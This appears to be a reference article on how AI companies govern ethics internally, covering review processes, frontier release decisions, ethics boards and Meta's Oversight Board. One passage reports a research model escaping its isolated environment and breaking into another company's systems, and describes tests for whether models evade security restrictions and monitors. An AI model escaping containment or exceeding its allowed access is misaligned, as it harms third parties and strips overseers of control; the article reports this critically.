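# Ethics governance inside AI companies: review processes, ethics boards, employee power and how far they bind

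## What internal ethics governance is and how to measure it

Internal ethics governance is the arrangements that a company building artificial intelligence (AI) uses to try to keep its products from doing harm. Some companies run review processes, in which staff assess a product or model before it goes ahead. Others have appointed ethics boards, groups of insiders or outsiders who advise or decide on ethical questions. Other arrangements include channels for employees' objections, published safety frameworks (rules on which model risks a company will test for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold), and ownership structures that give someone other than ordinary investors a say in who runs the company. Companies have adopted most of these voluntarily. Supporters hope that they make companies more cautious in decisions that outsiders would learn of too late. Critics suspect that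 companies will respect them only while doing so requires little sacrifice. Much of the disagreement is about how much power these arrangements really have, which depends first on how companies distribute power in general.

### Where authority in a company comes from

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its statute is a reasonable guide. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company's business, or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove them, with or without cause. The directors choose the chief executive and the other senior officers, or set the rules for choosing them. The chief executive runs the company day to day through managers, who direct the staff. An engineer or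 ethicist employed by the company therefore has only the authority that someone higher up has delegated, and that person can withdraw it.

Directors have wide discretion. *The Delaware Way*, an official explanation of the law by the State of Delaware, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among their decisions. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess such a decision, even one that turns out badly, if the directors made it carefully and in good faith and most of them had no conflicting interest. Directors may not break the law to make a profit, however, and they must make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them. But directors who consider an ethics board's warning and launch a lawful product anyway have normally done nothing that a court would punish. They also have a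 reason to launch, because they are expected to earn an adequate return for shareholders. The corporate governance principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, list this among a board of directors' chief responsibilities, alongside supervising managers.

An ethics board has no role of its own in this scheme. South Africa is a partial exception, since its Companies Act requires certain companies to have a social and ethics committee. Delaware directors can delegate their powers to a committee, but only directors may sit on it, so a panel of outside philosophers or staff engineers cannot be such a committee. The panel can advise the directors, who may rely in good faith on experts they have chosen with reasonable care. It can do more than advise only if someone who holds power grants it some.

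Grants of authority differ mainly in how easily the giver can take them back. A chief executive can order that no product launch without the ethics team's signature, and can cancel the order the following month. A board resolution binds the chief executive until the board repeals it. A charter can assign some of the board's powers to someone else, or let one class of shares elect particular directors so that ordinary investors don't control those seats. Both arrangements require founders or shareholders who are willing to give up control. A company can also sign a contract with an outside body. Staff have no formal authority to grant, but they can refuse work, resign or speak in public, and a company short of skilled people may give in.

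A company can have an oversight body without giving it power over decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored companies' safety frameworks, gave the AI developer Anthropic 75 per cent for having oversight bodies outside its board of directors, based on its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Yet in the version of Anthropic's policy that the review quotes, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether to deploy a model, then share the decision with the directors and the trust "before moving forward". That version gave the trust a right to be told before a release, but no right to refuse it. The trust also has a separate influence over who sits on the board, which works more slowly.

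### From principles to product decisions

The field began with documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of them, 88 per cent issued after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. Google and the German software company SAP both published theirs in 2018. Many of the documents named the same principles, with transparency appearing in 73, fairness in 68, the avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. But documents that shared a word often differed over what it meant and what anyone should do about it.

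That vagueness was one reason Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubted that the principles would change much. They resembled those of medical ethics, but he argued that AI development had nothing comparable to four things that make principles work in medicine. Doctors share the aim of looking after the patient's health and owe the patient a legal duty of loyalty, whereas AI developers' employers owed their first duty to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history from which to draw norms of good conduct. It has tested ways of putting principles into practice, such as ethics committees. Finally, doctors who break the rules can lose their licence to practise. Mittelstadt observed that a developer who signs up to a code without clear, enforceable obligations gives up nothing and immediately gains in reputation.

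Research on codes of conduct also suggests that having a code is not enough. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which the existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations had built it into their culture and actively enforced it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the effect of a code in software, using 11 short ethical scenarios with 63 students and 105 professional developers. Some participants were told to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. NC State (2018), the researchers' university, reported no significant difference in the answers. This is weak evidence about behaviour at work, because reading a code once is a light treatment and the participants were responding to invented scenarios, without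 a deadline or a manager. Still, the experiment does not support the hope that publishing principles would be enough.

Companies did go further than publishing principles. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work. The early studies describe company principles with little connection to the daily work of technical teams, and fairness tests improvised by individual enthusiasts. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialist jobs, compulsory checklists, internal audits and steering committees. Even so, more than 120 of the 161 report that companies often give this work lower priority than the rest of AI development, and many report that leaders resist it when it would cost money or delay a launch. Most of the studies rely on interviews, so they show how practitioners see their employers,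 and very few include direct observation of a decision being made. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft's research arm, so hostility towards the industry is an unlikely explanation for such an unflattering result.

### Ethics washing

A harsher reading of the same history is that the principles were never meant to settle product decisions. Ethics washing means using ethics bodies or principles to look responsible, or to avert regulation, without changing conduct. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner argues that ethics had become the easy option for policy makers who could not or would not regulate. He describes a conference panel at which a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, stressed how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for a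 scandal in which 1.6 million people's health data had changed hands without a legal basis.

Wagner proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethics initiative seriously:

- early and regular participation by the people it affects;
- independent oversight from outside;
- openness about why the company took its decisions;
- a stable and justified list of standards;
- no use of ethics as a substitute for fundamental rights;
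- a clear statement of how the commitments relate to the law, and of what happens when the two conflict.

These are useful conditions, but a body could meet all six and still have no power to stop a product.

More recent definitions come closer to that point. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, applies the term ethics washing to cases where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) distinguishes this from ethics suppression, where oversight exists on paper and its staff may be sincere, but it has little effect on decisions. This can happen when reviewers run out of time as development speeds up, when responsibility is scattered across departments, or when people with concerns can't reach anyone able to act. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using governance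 documents, public statements and published reports. These sources show which structures exist more clearly than how they lost influence, so his account is more useful for distinguishing the two problems than for measuring them. The distinction matters for remedies because a better procedure might help sincere reviewers who lack time and authority, but it won't fix a company that only wants the reputation.

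### Three measures

Neither problem is visible on an organisation chart. The three measures below, each with its own ladder, were devised for this reference to compare structures that otherwise have little in common.

Ambition is how much a structure may decide, and it has four levels. The lowest is advice, where the body may give an opinion but the company need not ask for it. The next is review, where the company must submit the product for examination before launch but may go ahead whatever the finding. The third is delay, where the body can hold a launch for a fixed time or until the company meets some condition. The highest is a veto. Ambition also depends on the subject matter, because a veto over one feature gives a body less power than a veto over a whole product or the company's strategy.

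Independence is how far the structure lies outside the control of the people who profit from the product. It depends mostly on who appoints the members, who pays them, who supplies their information, and who can remove them or close the body down. A structure moves up one level for each of these four roles held by someone who does not profit from the product. The scale runs from a product division that picks, pays, briefs and can dismiss its own reviewers to a body for which outsiders do all four. The count is crude, and information is the easiest of the four to overlook. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out that a company can withhold facts from an outside board, deliver them late or bury them in long documents, while insiders hear a good deal just by being at the company.

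Enforceability concerns what happens when a company ignores the structure or breaks its own rule. At the lowest level nothing happens, except perhaps that the chief executive is displeased, and he may change his mind. The next level is publicity, including resignations and open letters, followed by breach of contract and then a legal penalty, such as a fine or a court order. A contract binds a company less than it seems to. Schuett and colleagues note that an ethics board cannot force a company to follow even a binding decision, and that the worst legal result for the company is liability under the contract. A company planning a profitable launch can weigh that liability against the expected revenue. Enforceability also depends on who can invoke the consequences. If only the company and its ethics board are parties to a contract, a user harmed by the product will usually have no claim under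 it, and a board that wants to avoid conflict may never bring one.

Structures seldom rank equally high on all three ladders. If a head of safety must sign off on every launch but reports to the executive in charge of sales, her role is at the top of the ladder for ambition and the bottom for independence, and the executive's decision to overrule her need not have any consequence. The ethics board of Axon, which makes police equipment, was close to the reverse. Its members were mostly outsiders who could only advise, and when the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them, nine of the eleven resigned publicly. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decisions on what may appear on Facebook and Instagram, and in 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board whose decisions bound its company. But the board's remit is limited to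 content, so it cannot decide whether Meta should launch a product.

Combining the three positions into a single score would therefore mislead. A veto achieves little if the chief executive can immediately dismiss whoever holds it, and so does complete independence if nobody has to consult the body. The measures also conflict with one another. A more independent board takes longer to learn what is going on inside the company, and fewer companies will agree to create a board with stronger powers.

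### A case to test them on

Suppose a company is six weeks from launching a companion chatbot, a program that talks with users as a friend might. The company's own tests show that when users mention self-harm, the bot's replies sometimes draw them further into the subject. Fixing this would delay the launch and cost the company a large sum. Who can stop the launch?

If the company has published principles and nothing else, the tester who found the fault cannot stop the launch. She can report the fault, refuse to work on the product or resign, but only someone above her can change the launch date. A principle such as "avoid harm" won't settle the argument, because the product team can reply that the bot comforts lonely people and that every week of delay leaves them without it. The chief executive can stop the launch, and the directors can overrule the chief executive, whether to stop the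 launch or let it proceed. Shareholders could replace the directors, but are unlikely to manage it within six weeks unless one of them holds most of the votes. If the directors study the test results, take advice and decide in good faith to go ahead, the business judgment rule will probably protect them, provided the launch breaks no law. The decision therefore rests with the chief executive and the directors, who must also explain to shareholders what a delay has cost.

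## The case for review processes built into product work

Supporters of review processes accept that the chief executive will usually have the last word on a launch, but they want to change what happens before that. In the chatbot case, the tester has found a serious fault six weeks before launch and has no reliable way to get it to anyone who can move the date. A review process gives her one by requiring a named person to deal with her finding before the launch. The company also keeps a written record of what it knew and who chose to proceed.

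Supporters of built-in review take financial compliance as their model. American law requires a bank to appoint an officer to run its controls against money laundering. Once staff detect a suspicious transaction, the bank generally has 30 days to report it to the government, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, and it must keep a copy of the report for five years. Reporting an odd transfer is an ordinary part of a clerk's job, so it doesn't take courage or a talent for persuasion. Supporters want ethics to work the same way, with an owner, a deadline and a record for every finding.

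Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed a detailed process of this kind in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). They pointed out that outside investigators usually examine a system after it has begun to affect people, when its faults may be hard to trace. Staff can examine it while the design can still change, and they have access to training data and unfinished versions that outsiders rarely see. In the proposed process, each stage of the examination produces documents, which together show how well the product fits the company's declared principles. A company that launches hundreds of AI features a year also needs a procedure that ordinary managers can follow, because it can't assemble a panel of ethicists for each one.

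Unlike AI companies, banks answer to a regulator for how well their compliance processes work. TD Bank had a compliance department, but American prosecutors found that executives had held its budget flat while the bank's risks grew. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3 billion. An AI company mostly writes its own rules and appoints its own reviewers, so the managers above those reviewers decide how strong the review process is.

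### Product reviews at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft has run its Sensitive Uses review programme since 2019. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, a product needs this review if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Software that decides who gets health care first would meet the first criterion, and a camera system that might deter people from gathering in public would meet the third. Teams building such products must notify the Office of Responsible AI, a central department, and take extra governance steps, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, which the OECD publishes.

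The office then works with the product's engineers, or with the staff adapting it for a customer, and advises them on the risks. Other central teams test the product, including a red team that attacks systems to find their faults and carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. The office sits under a Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents, which holds quarterly oversight meetings and is led jointly by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The company's responsible AI leaders also report regularly to a committee of the board of directors.

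The programme has handled more than 1,900 submissions in seven years, and almost a quarter of them, over 450, arrived between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30 per cent of these recent submissions concerned agents and other software that acts with some autonomy, and nearly 30 per cent concerned systems that Microsoft was building for particular customers.

Generative AI products also go through a broader review, which handled nearly 2,500 cases in the same year, or about ten every working day. To cope with that volume, Microsoft asks employees a few factual questions and automatically routes them to the requirements that fit their answers. Experts therefore don't have to study every minor feature. But product staff also gain some influence over how closely their work is reviewed, since a wrong or optimistic answer can subject a risky product to lighter requirements. Microsoft says it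 has added quality controls to catch this.

Microsoft says the reviewers give guidance and check before release that teams have addressed the risks. This places the process at least at the review level of the ambition ladder, but it doesn't establish that the office could refuse a product over the objections of a powerful division. There is some evidence that reviews change products. In 2022 Microsoft said that a Sensitive Uses review had led it to restrict who could buy Custom Neural Voice, which imitates a person's speech, and to add technical checks that the speaker was taking part. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that the company also claims to have declined to build some applications. These examples are more informative than the total number of reviews, which doesn't show how many ended in a refusal or a costly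 change.

Google began with a clearer escalation process, which it described in December 2018, six months after publishing its AI Principles. A responsible innovation team made the first assessment, a group of senior experts advised on harder cases, and a council of senior executives settled the hardest. By then, Google had completed more than 100 reviews. Most projects passed, some were changed, and Google decided not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions. WIRED reported in January 2024 that the responsible innovation team had carried out over 500 reviews in the previous year and that Google was splitting it up, which a company can do as easily as it reorganises any other department.

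Google (2025) still tied its checks before and after launch to the AI Principles, but the review route now depends on the product. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves models for release, while applications that use those models go through central expert risk reviews and their own launch forums. A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Google's parent, Alphabet, advises on long-term risks and opportunities.

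Because the DeepMind forum approves releases, it can also withhold approval, which gives it more power than a body that only gives guidance. It is no more independent, though, because Google's management runs it. For Gemini 3, released in late 2025, Google published its test results against the danger thresholds in its safety framework and its reasons for considering the model safe to release. It also gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside firms. Outsiders can criticise this reasoning, but they can't tell how often the forum turns a model down.

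### Who decides on a frontier release

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones, have a separate chain of decisions for the gravest risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out an unusually explicit one. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development, and defines two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI promises not to release it without adequate safeguards. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

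Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, a more limited release or stronger safeguards, or ask for more evidence.

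The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. A committee of the board of directors can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Under the framework, the advisory group cannot "filibuster", because OpenAI's leadership can decide without its participation. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who settles any disagreement among them. The group scores zero out of four on the independence ladder because the company appoints its members, pays them, gives them their information and can replace them.

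A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that a single decision-maker can't blame a committee, and an executive who overrules the group has to do so against a documented recommendation. OpenAI also lets employees request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so an executive who ignored a clear warning would have to expect colleagues to find out. But the promise not to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards depends heavily on what counts as adequate, and the person who decides that also answers for the company's revenue.

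OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a longer process. The company now divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. OpenAI had tightened its requirements after a research model escaped its isolated environment in July and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

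The review before staff use is needed because employees may give a new model access to the internet, their internal messages and OpenAI's source code, so it can do damage long before any customer sees it. Staff first test whether the model tries to get round security restrictions and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. They also replay records of past programming work to see how it behaves in realistic tasks. Before public release, they run further safety tests and review the alarms that monitors raised during staff use. Outsiders also test the most capable models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, which suggests that its involvement is not always automatic.

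OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes extending the same discipline to training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the comprehensive written arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power companies use. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration and says AI's unpredictability makes it hard to reach.

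OpenAI has delayed training and withheld a model while the framework has been in place. In August 2026 it disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its next model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. It also warned that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached that threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so, and said that stronger safeguards had to follow. OpenAI never released one version, GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions show that managers can accept delay when they take a danger seriously, but the framework gives the advisory group no way to impose a delay on managers who don't.

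### Three lines and internal audit

Risk managers in banking and other industries have a standard way of dividing this work, called the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors published the current version in 2020. The first line is the managers who make and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second is specialists who set standards, help the managers and challenge their judgements. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors rather than to the managers whose work it examines.

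In an AI company, the chatbot's product team would be the first line. A department such as Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI belongs to the second line, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group roughly fits there too. Second-line staff are more useful when they help a team design a safeguard, but the more they help, the harder they will find it to say later that the safeguard has failed.

Internal auditors could check how the review process works without judging the ethics of the products themselves. They might take fifty finished cases and check whether the team met each condition before the launch date. They could search the company's list of products for any that should have triggered a review and didn't, which would test the sort of self-classification that Microsoft uses. They could also count how often executives had overruled the reviewers, and in whose favour. Their findings would give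 directors information that doesn't come from the people whose bonuses depend on launching.

*Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (Schuett, 2024) argues that internal auditors could find risk practices that don't work, give directors more accurate information and act as a contact for whistleblowers. The paper also acknowledges that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors being good enough to recognise a bad practice. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) similarly asks developers of the most capable models to make someone, such as the head of internal audit, responsible for internal assurance.

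Many British banks had three lines of defence before the 2008 financial crisis, and a parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the system had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". The commission found that it had blurred responsibility and that staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. Adding a third line would help an AI company much more if its directors wanted to know what was going on.

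### When reviewers approve the harm

The danger discussed so far is that executives ignore reviewers, but at Meta the reviewers themselves approved the rules for its chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters published details of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. Staff and contractors used it to decide which answers were acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. It allowed the bots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations, give false medical information, and help users argue that black people are less intelligent than white people.

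The document recorded that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it, so nobody had bypassed the review. The reviewers had considered the subject closely enough to draw fine distinctions, such as forbidding a bot to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but they had still permitted romantic talk with children.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, told Reuters that the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. If Stone was right, several departments had approved a standard that contradicted company policy, and no later check had caught it.

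Reuters also reported, citing two former employees, that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded managers for moving too cautiously with chatbot companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on that account. It doesn't prove that the reviewers gave way to him, but it shows why the number of signatures is a poor measure of safety. Lawyers, policy staff and engineers may bring different expertise, but they all eventually report to the same chief executive and may share an understanding of what he wants.

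Because Meta had written its standard down and listed the departments that approved it, journalists could establish what the company had permitted and who had agreed to it. An informal understanding among engineers would have been much harder to expose, which is one point in favor of formal review. But the record protected children only after it reached someone outside the company. A review process needs to include some check on its own standards, such as scrutiny by child-safety specialists who had no part in writing them, or an audit that compares approved answers with the policies those answers are meant to apply.

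### When the company rewrites the rule

Reviewers need a rule to apply, and the company that wrote the rule can replace it. Google's 2018 AI Principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose principal purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025, Google published new principles without the list. They call instead for human oversight, respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh their foreseeable risks.

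Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Companies and governments that shared democratic values should, in their view, work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. Google adds in its 2026 report that the update reflected its latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks. Even if these reasons are sound, the change meant that an employee assessing a targeting system could no longer point to a prohibition. She had to show instead that the harm outweighed the benefit, in an argument where the other side could cite national defence.

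Anthropic made a more specific promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would help nobody if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone.

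The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds regular public risk reports, a published list of safety goals and outside review in some circumstances. According to TIME, Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

These are serious reasons. A safety rule written in 2023 may well rest on poor guesses about 2026, and a careful company that stops alone could leave the frontier to careless ones. But competition was foreseeable when Anthropic made the promise, and the promise was valuable mainly because it would hold when it became hard to keep. The change also shows a limit of the enforceability ladder used here. A company that rewrites its own rule before breaking it avoids any penalty for non-compliance, however severe, whereas a bank can't amend the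 law that sets its deadline for reporting suspicious transactions.

OpenAI has built some of this flexibility into its framework. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It also promises to remain more protective than the rival. Setting these conditions in advance is better than deciding on an exception under pressure. However, wider changes to the framework go through the same process as a release, in which the advisory group makes a recommendation and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

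A company could make its rules harder to change without making them permanent. It could apply the old version to any product already under review, publish proposed changes some months before they take effect, or require consent from someone who doesn't run the business. Anthropic's earlier policy made changes somewhat harder by requiring the directors to approve them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. That requirement didn't preserve the pause commitment, and would have done so only if the directors had disagreed with the executives.

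### The companion chatbot under review

Suppose the chatbot company has copied Microsoft's process. In the first week, the product team answers the routing questions. The tester's results suggest possible psychological injury, so the launch becomes a sensitive use and the central office opens a file. A bot sold as a friend may also conflict with a policy like the one Microsoft adopted last year for emotionally sensitive conversations, even when nobody mentions self-harm. That policy requires measures against humanlike behaviour, limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, and extra protection for young people.

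Over the next two weeks the red team measures how often the bad replies occur, whether long conversations make them worse and how the bot treats users who appear to be teenagers. The reviewers then require the bot to stop prolonging conversations about self-harm and direct users to help, the company to keep minors out, and the launch to wait until a repeat test meets a stated standard. This is much better for the tester, who has not had to threaten to resign or find a sympathetic executive. Several colleagues with relevant expertise now share her concern.

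The head of the product objects that the repairs will take three months. She offers to launch on time with a warning message and fix the replies afterwards. The reviewers reject this, and the dispute goes to a council of executives, some of whom have revenue targets. In the fifth week it reaches the chief executive. Many chief executives would choose the delay, if only because the risk is now specific and their names will be on the decision. But a chief executive determined to launch can still overrule the reviewers, or have the policy amended so that a warning message is enough.

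A process that covered only frontier risks might never review a companion bot. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In 2025 the company removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, and it now studies its products' effects on emotional well-being outside the framework. A companion bot could harm many users, one at a time, without reaching any of the framework's thresholds. The company also needs an ordinary product review, with reviewers who know something about suicide prevention.

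If the chief executive launches anyway, the file will contain the test results, the reviewers' conditions and the decision to set those conditions aside. An auditor could bring the file to the directors, and a court might later order the company to hand it to a bereaved family's lawyers. That prospect gives an executive a reason to listen to the reviewers, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to discourage frank language in the file. The file may also protect directors who approved a lawful launch, as evidence that they took advice first.

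## The case for ethics boards and outside advisers

Everyone who examines the chatbot in a process like Microsoft's works for the company that wants to sell it. Supporters of ethics boards want a judgement from people whose income and careers don't depend on the product. Medical research gives them a precedent. Under American rules for most federally funded research on people, a review board must include at least one member from outside the institution, and the institution's officials can't approve a study that the board has rejected.

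Outsiders may also know things that staff don't. A product team can measure how often a bot gives a dangerous reply, but a psychiatrist who treats suicidal teenagers has a better idea of how that reply might affect one of them. Some outsiders also share what they learn. Former members of the ethics board at Axon, the police equipment maker, said in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had learned from serving on the board what police suppliers were thinking of building, so they could warn the public and suggest remedies to legislators. The company benefits too, because customers have more reason to trust approval from people it can't promote or dismiss.

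### Five design choices

Whether a board delivers any of this depends on how the company sets it up. Schuett and colleagues divide the board's design into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources.

A board could advise the directors, oversee the release of models and research, help assess risks, check how the company manages them, interpret its ethics principles and hear from whistleblowers. These jobs suit different people. A member needs standing and a good relationship with the directors to argue them out of a partnership with an army. She needs specialist skills and a lot of time to check risk management, which most part-time advisers lack. A board can even make a company less careful if other teams assess risks less thoroughly because they expect the board to catch what they miss.

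For an ethics board, the main choice of legal structure is between a group of employees and a separate organisation. Employees have better access to information, and Microsoft's Aether committee, an internal group that advises the company's leaders, gets more by regularly inviting engineers to its working groups. But senior managers can disband an internal board when they like, and its members risk their careers when they object.

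An internal board also can't normally bind the company in law. A contract needs two parties, and a committee of employees is part of the company, so nobody can sue if the chief executive ignores it. An external board can be a separate legal person, such as a nonprofit, so the company can sign an enforceable contract with the board promising not to launch a product without its consent.

Even then, a court will usually order whoever broke the contract to pay the other party for its loss. That may come to very little, since an ethics board loses almost nothing when a harmful chatbot goes on sale. The two sides can agree on a penalty in advance, as Schuett and colleagues suggest, but American courts generally won't enforce a sum far above any plausible loss. Judges can order a company to keep its promise, for example by withdrawing the product, but they treat such orders as exceptional.

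Schuett and colleagues recommend that a special committee with enough time and knowledge choose the board's first members. If the board chooses their successors, the company can't gradually fill it with friends. Members also need protection against dismissal for unwelcome decisions. Pay and hours matter too. Axon paid each member of its board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, and the board held two official meetings a year. Few established professors or lawyers would depend on that income, but nobody can follow a fast-changing product closely in two meetings a year.

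Voting rules can determine whether a launch goes ahead. A board that needs a two-thirds majority to object will let more launches through than one that needs the same majority to approve. A board that meets only when the company asks can't deal with an emergency that the company doesn't want to discuss.

The last choice is how the board gets its money and information. A company that pays a board directly can use the payments as leverage, so Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, such as a trust funded several years ahead. They also advise boards to cross-check what they hear, because managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative.

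They see ethics boards as only an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates work others could do.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta agreed to be bound by a board's decisions about what people may post. It funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has paid in. The trust owns a limited liability company that employs the board's staff, contracts with its members and provides the board's services to Meta. According to Lawfare, Facebook, as Meta was then called, started the trust with $130 million, meant to last six years, and selected its six individual trustees. A professional trust company, Brown Brothers Harriman, serves alongside them. As Facebook explained in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019), the trust manages payroll, accounts and the annual budget, so the board's members don't have to ask Meta for their pay.

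Meta chose the Oversight Board's first co-chairs and selected the other founding members with them, but it no longer has that power. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a committee of members screens candidates, the full board votes on each one, and the managers of the limited liability company formally appoint those who win a majority. Members serve three-year terms, for at most nine years. A member can be removed only for breaching the code of conduct, and only if two-thirds of the other members vote for removal and the managers and trustees agree. The charter of the Oversight Board (2023) forbids the trustees to remove a member over a content decision or to make anyone's pay depend on one. The managers can remove co-chairs from that post without a board vote, though they remain members.

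Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the board for a review, and Meta can refer difficult posts itself. The board chooses which cases to hear. A panel then decides whether the post should stay up, and Meta must carry out the decision promptly unless doing so could break the law. Meta need only examine whether applying the decision to identical posts elsewhere is technically and operationally feasible.

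Meta must consider the Oversight Board's policy recommendations and explain publicly what it has done about them, but it may turn them down. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, the board made more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and Meta implemented about 75 per cent of them. That is a good record for non-binding advice, although this counts a clearer notice to users the same as a change in what Meta forbids.

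Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, but its role is advisory in almost everything else. It also judges posts mainly by Meta's own policies and values, so Meta can lose a case and later rewrite the policy. Changing the board's powers is harder, because amending its charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the individual trustees and a majority of the board. OpenAI and Anthropic can change their safety frameworks without the consent of any comparable outside body.

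The board scores two out of four for independence, compared with zero for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. It gets one point because people outside Meta now choose its members, and another because the trust pays them, at least while it has money. It gets no point for information because Meta supplies much of what the board needs to decide a case, and none for survival because Meta can stop topping up the trust, even though it can't dismiss members.

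That weakness became important in 2026. According to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), Meta promised in 2024 to provide at least $30 million a year for three years. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company had cut the board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts for the next two years and told members that it might stop paying after 2028. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs. One option under discussion was to break with Meta, after which the trust would set up a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

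In May 2026 Carozza, one of the co-chairs, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money from Meta would secure the board's operations through 2028. Reuters reported that the board hadn't disclosed the amount. MediaPost put it at $13 million, less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024. The trust has protected the board from sudden retaliation, because Meta can't withdraw the trust's money in response to an unwelcome ruling, but it can't ensure that Meta will continue to want a board.

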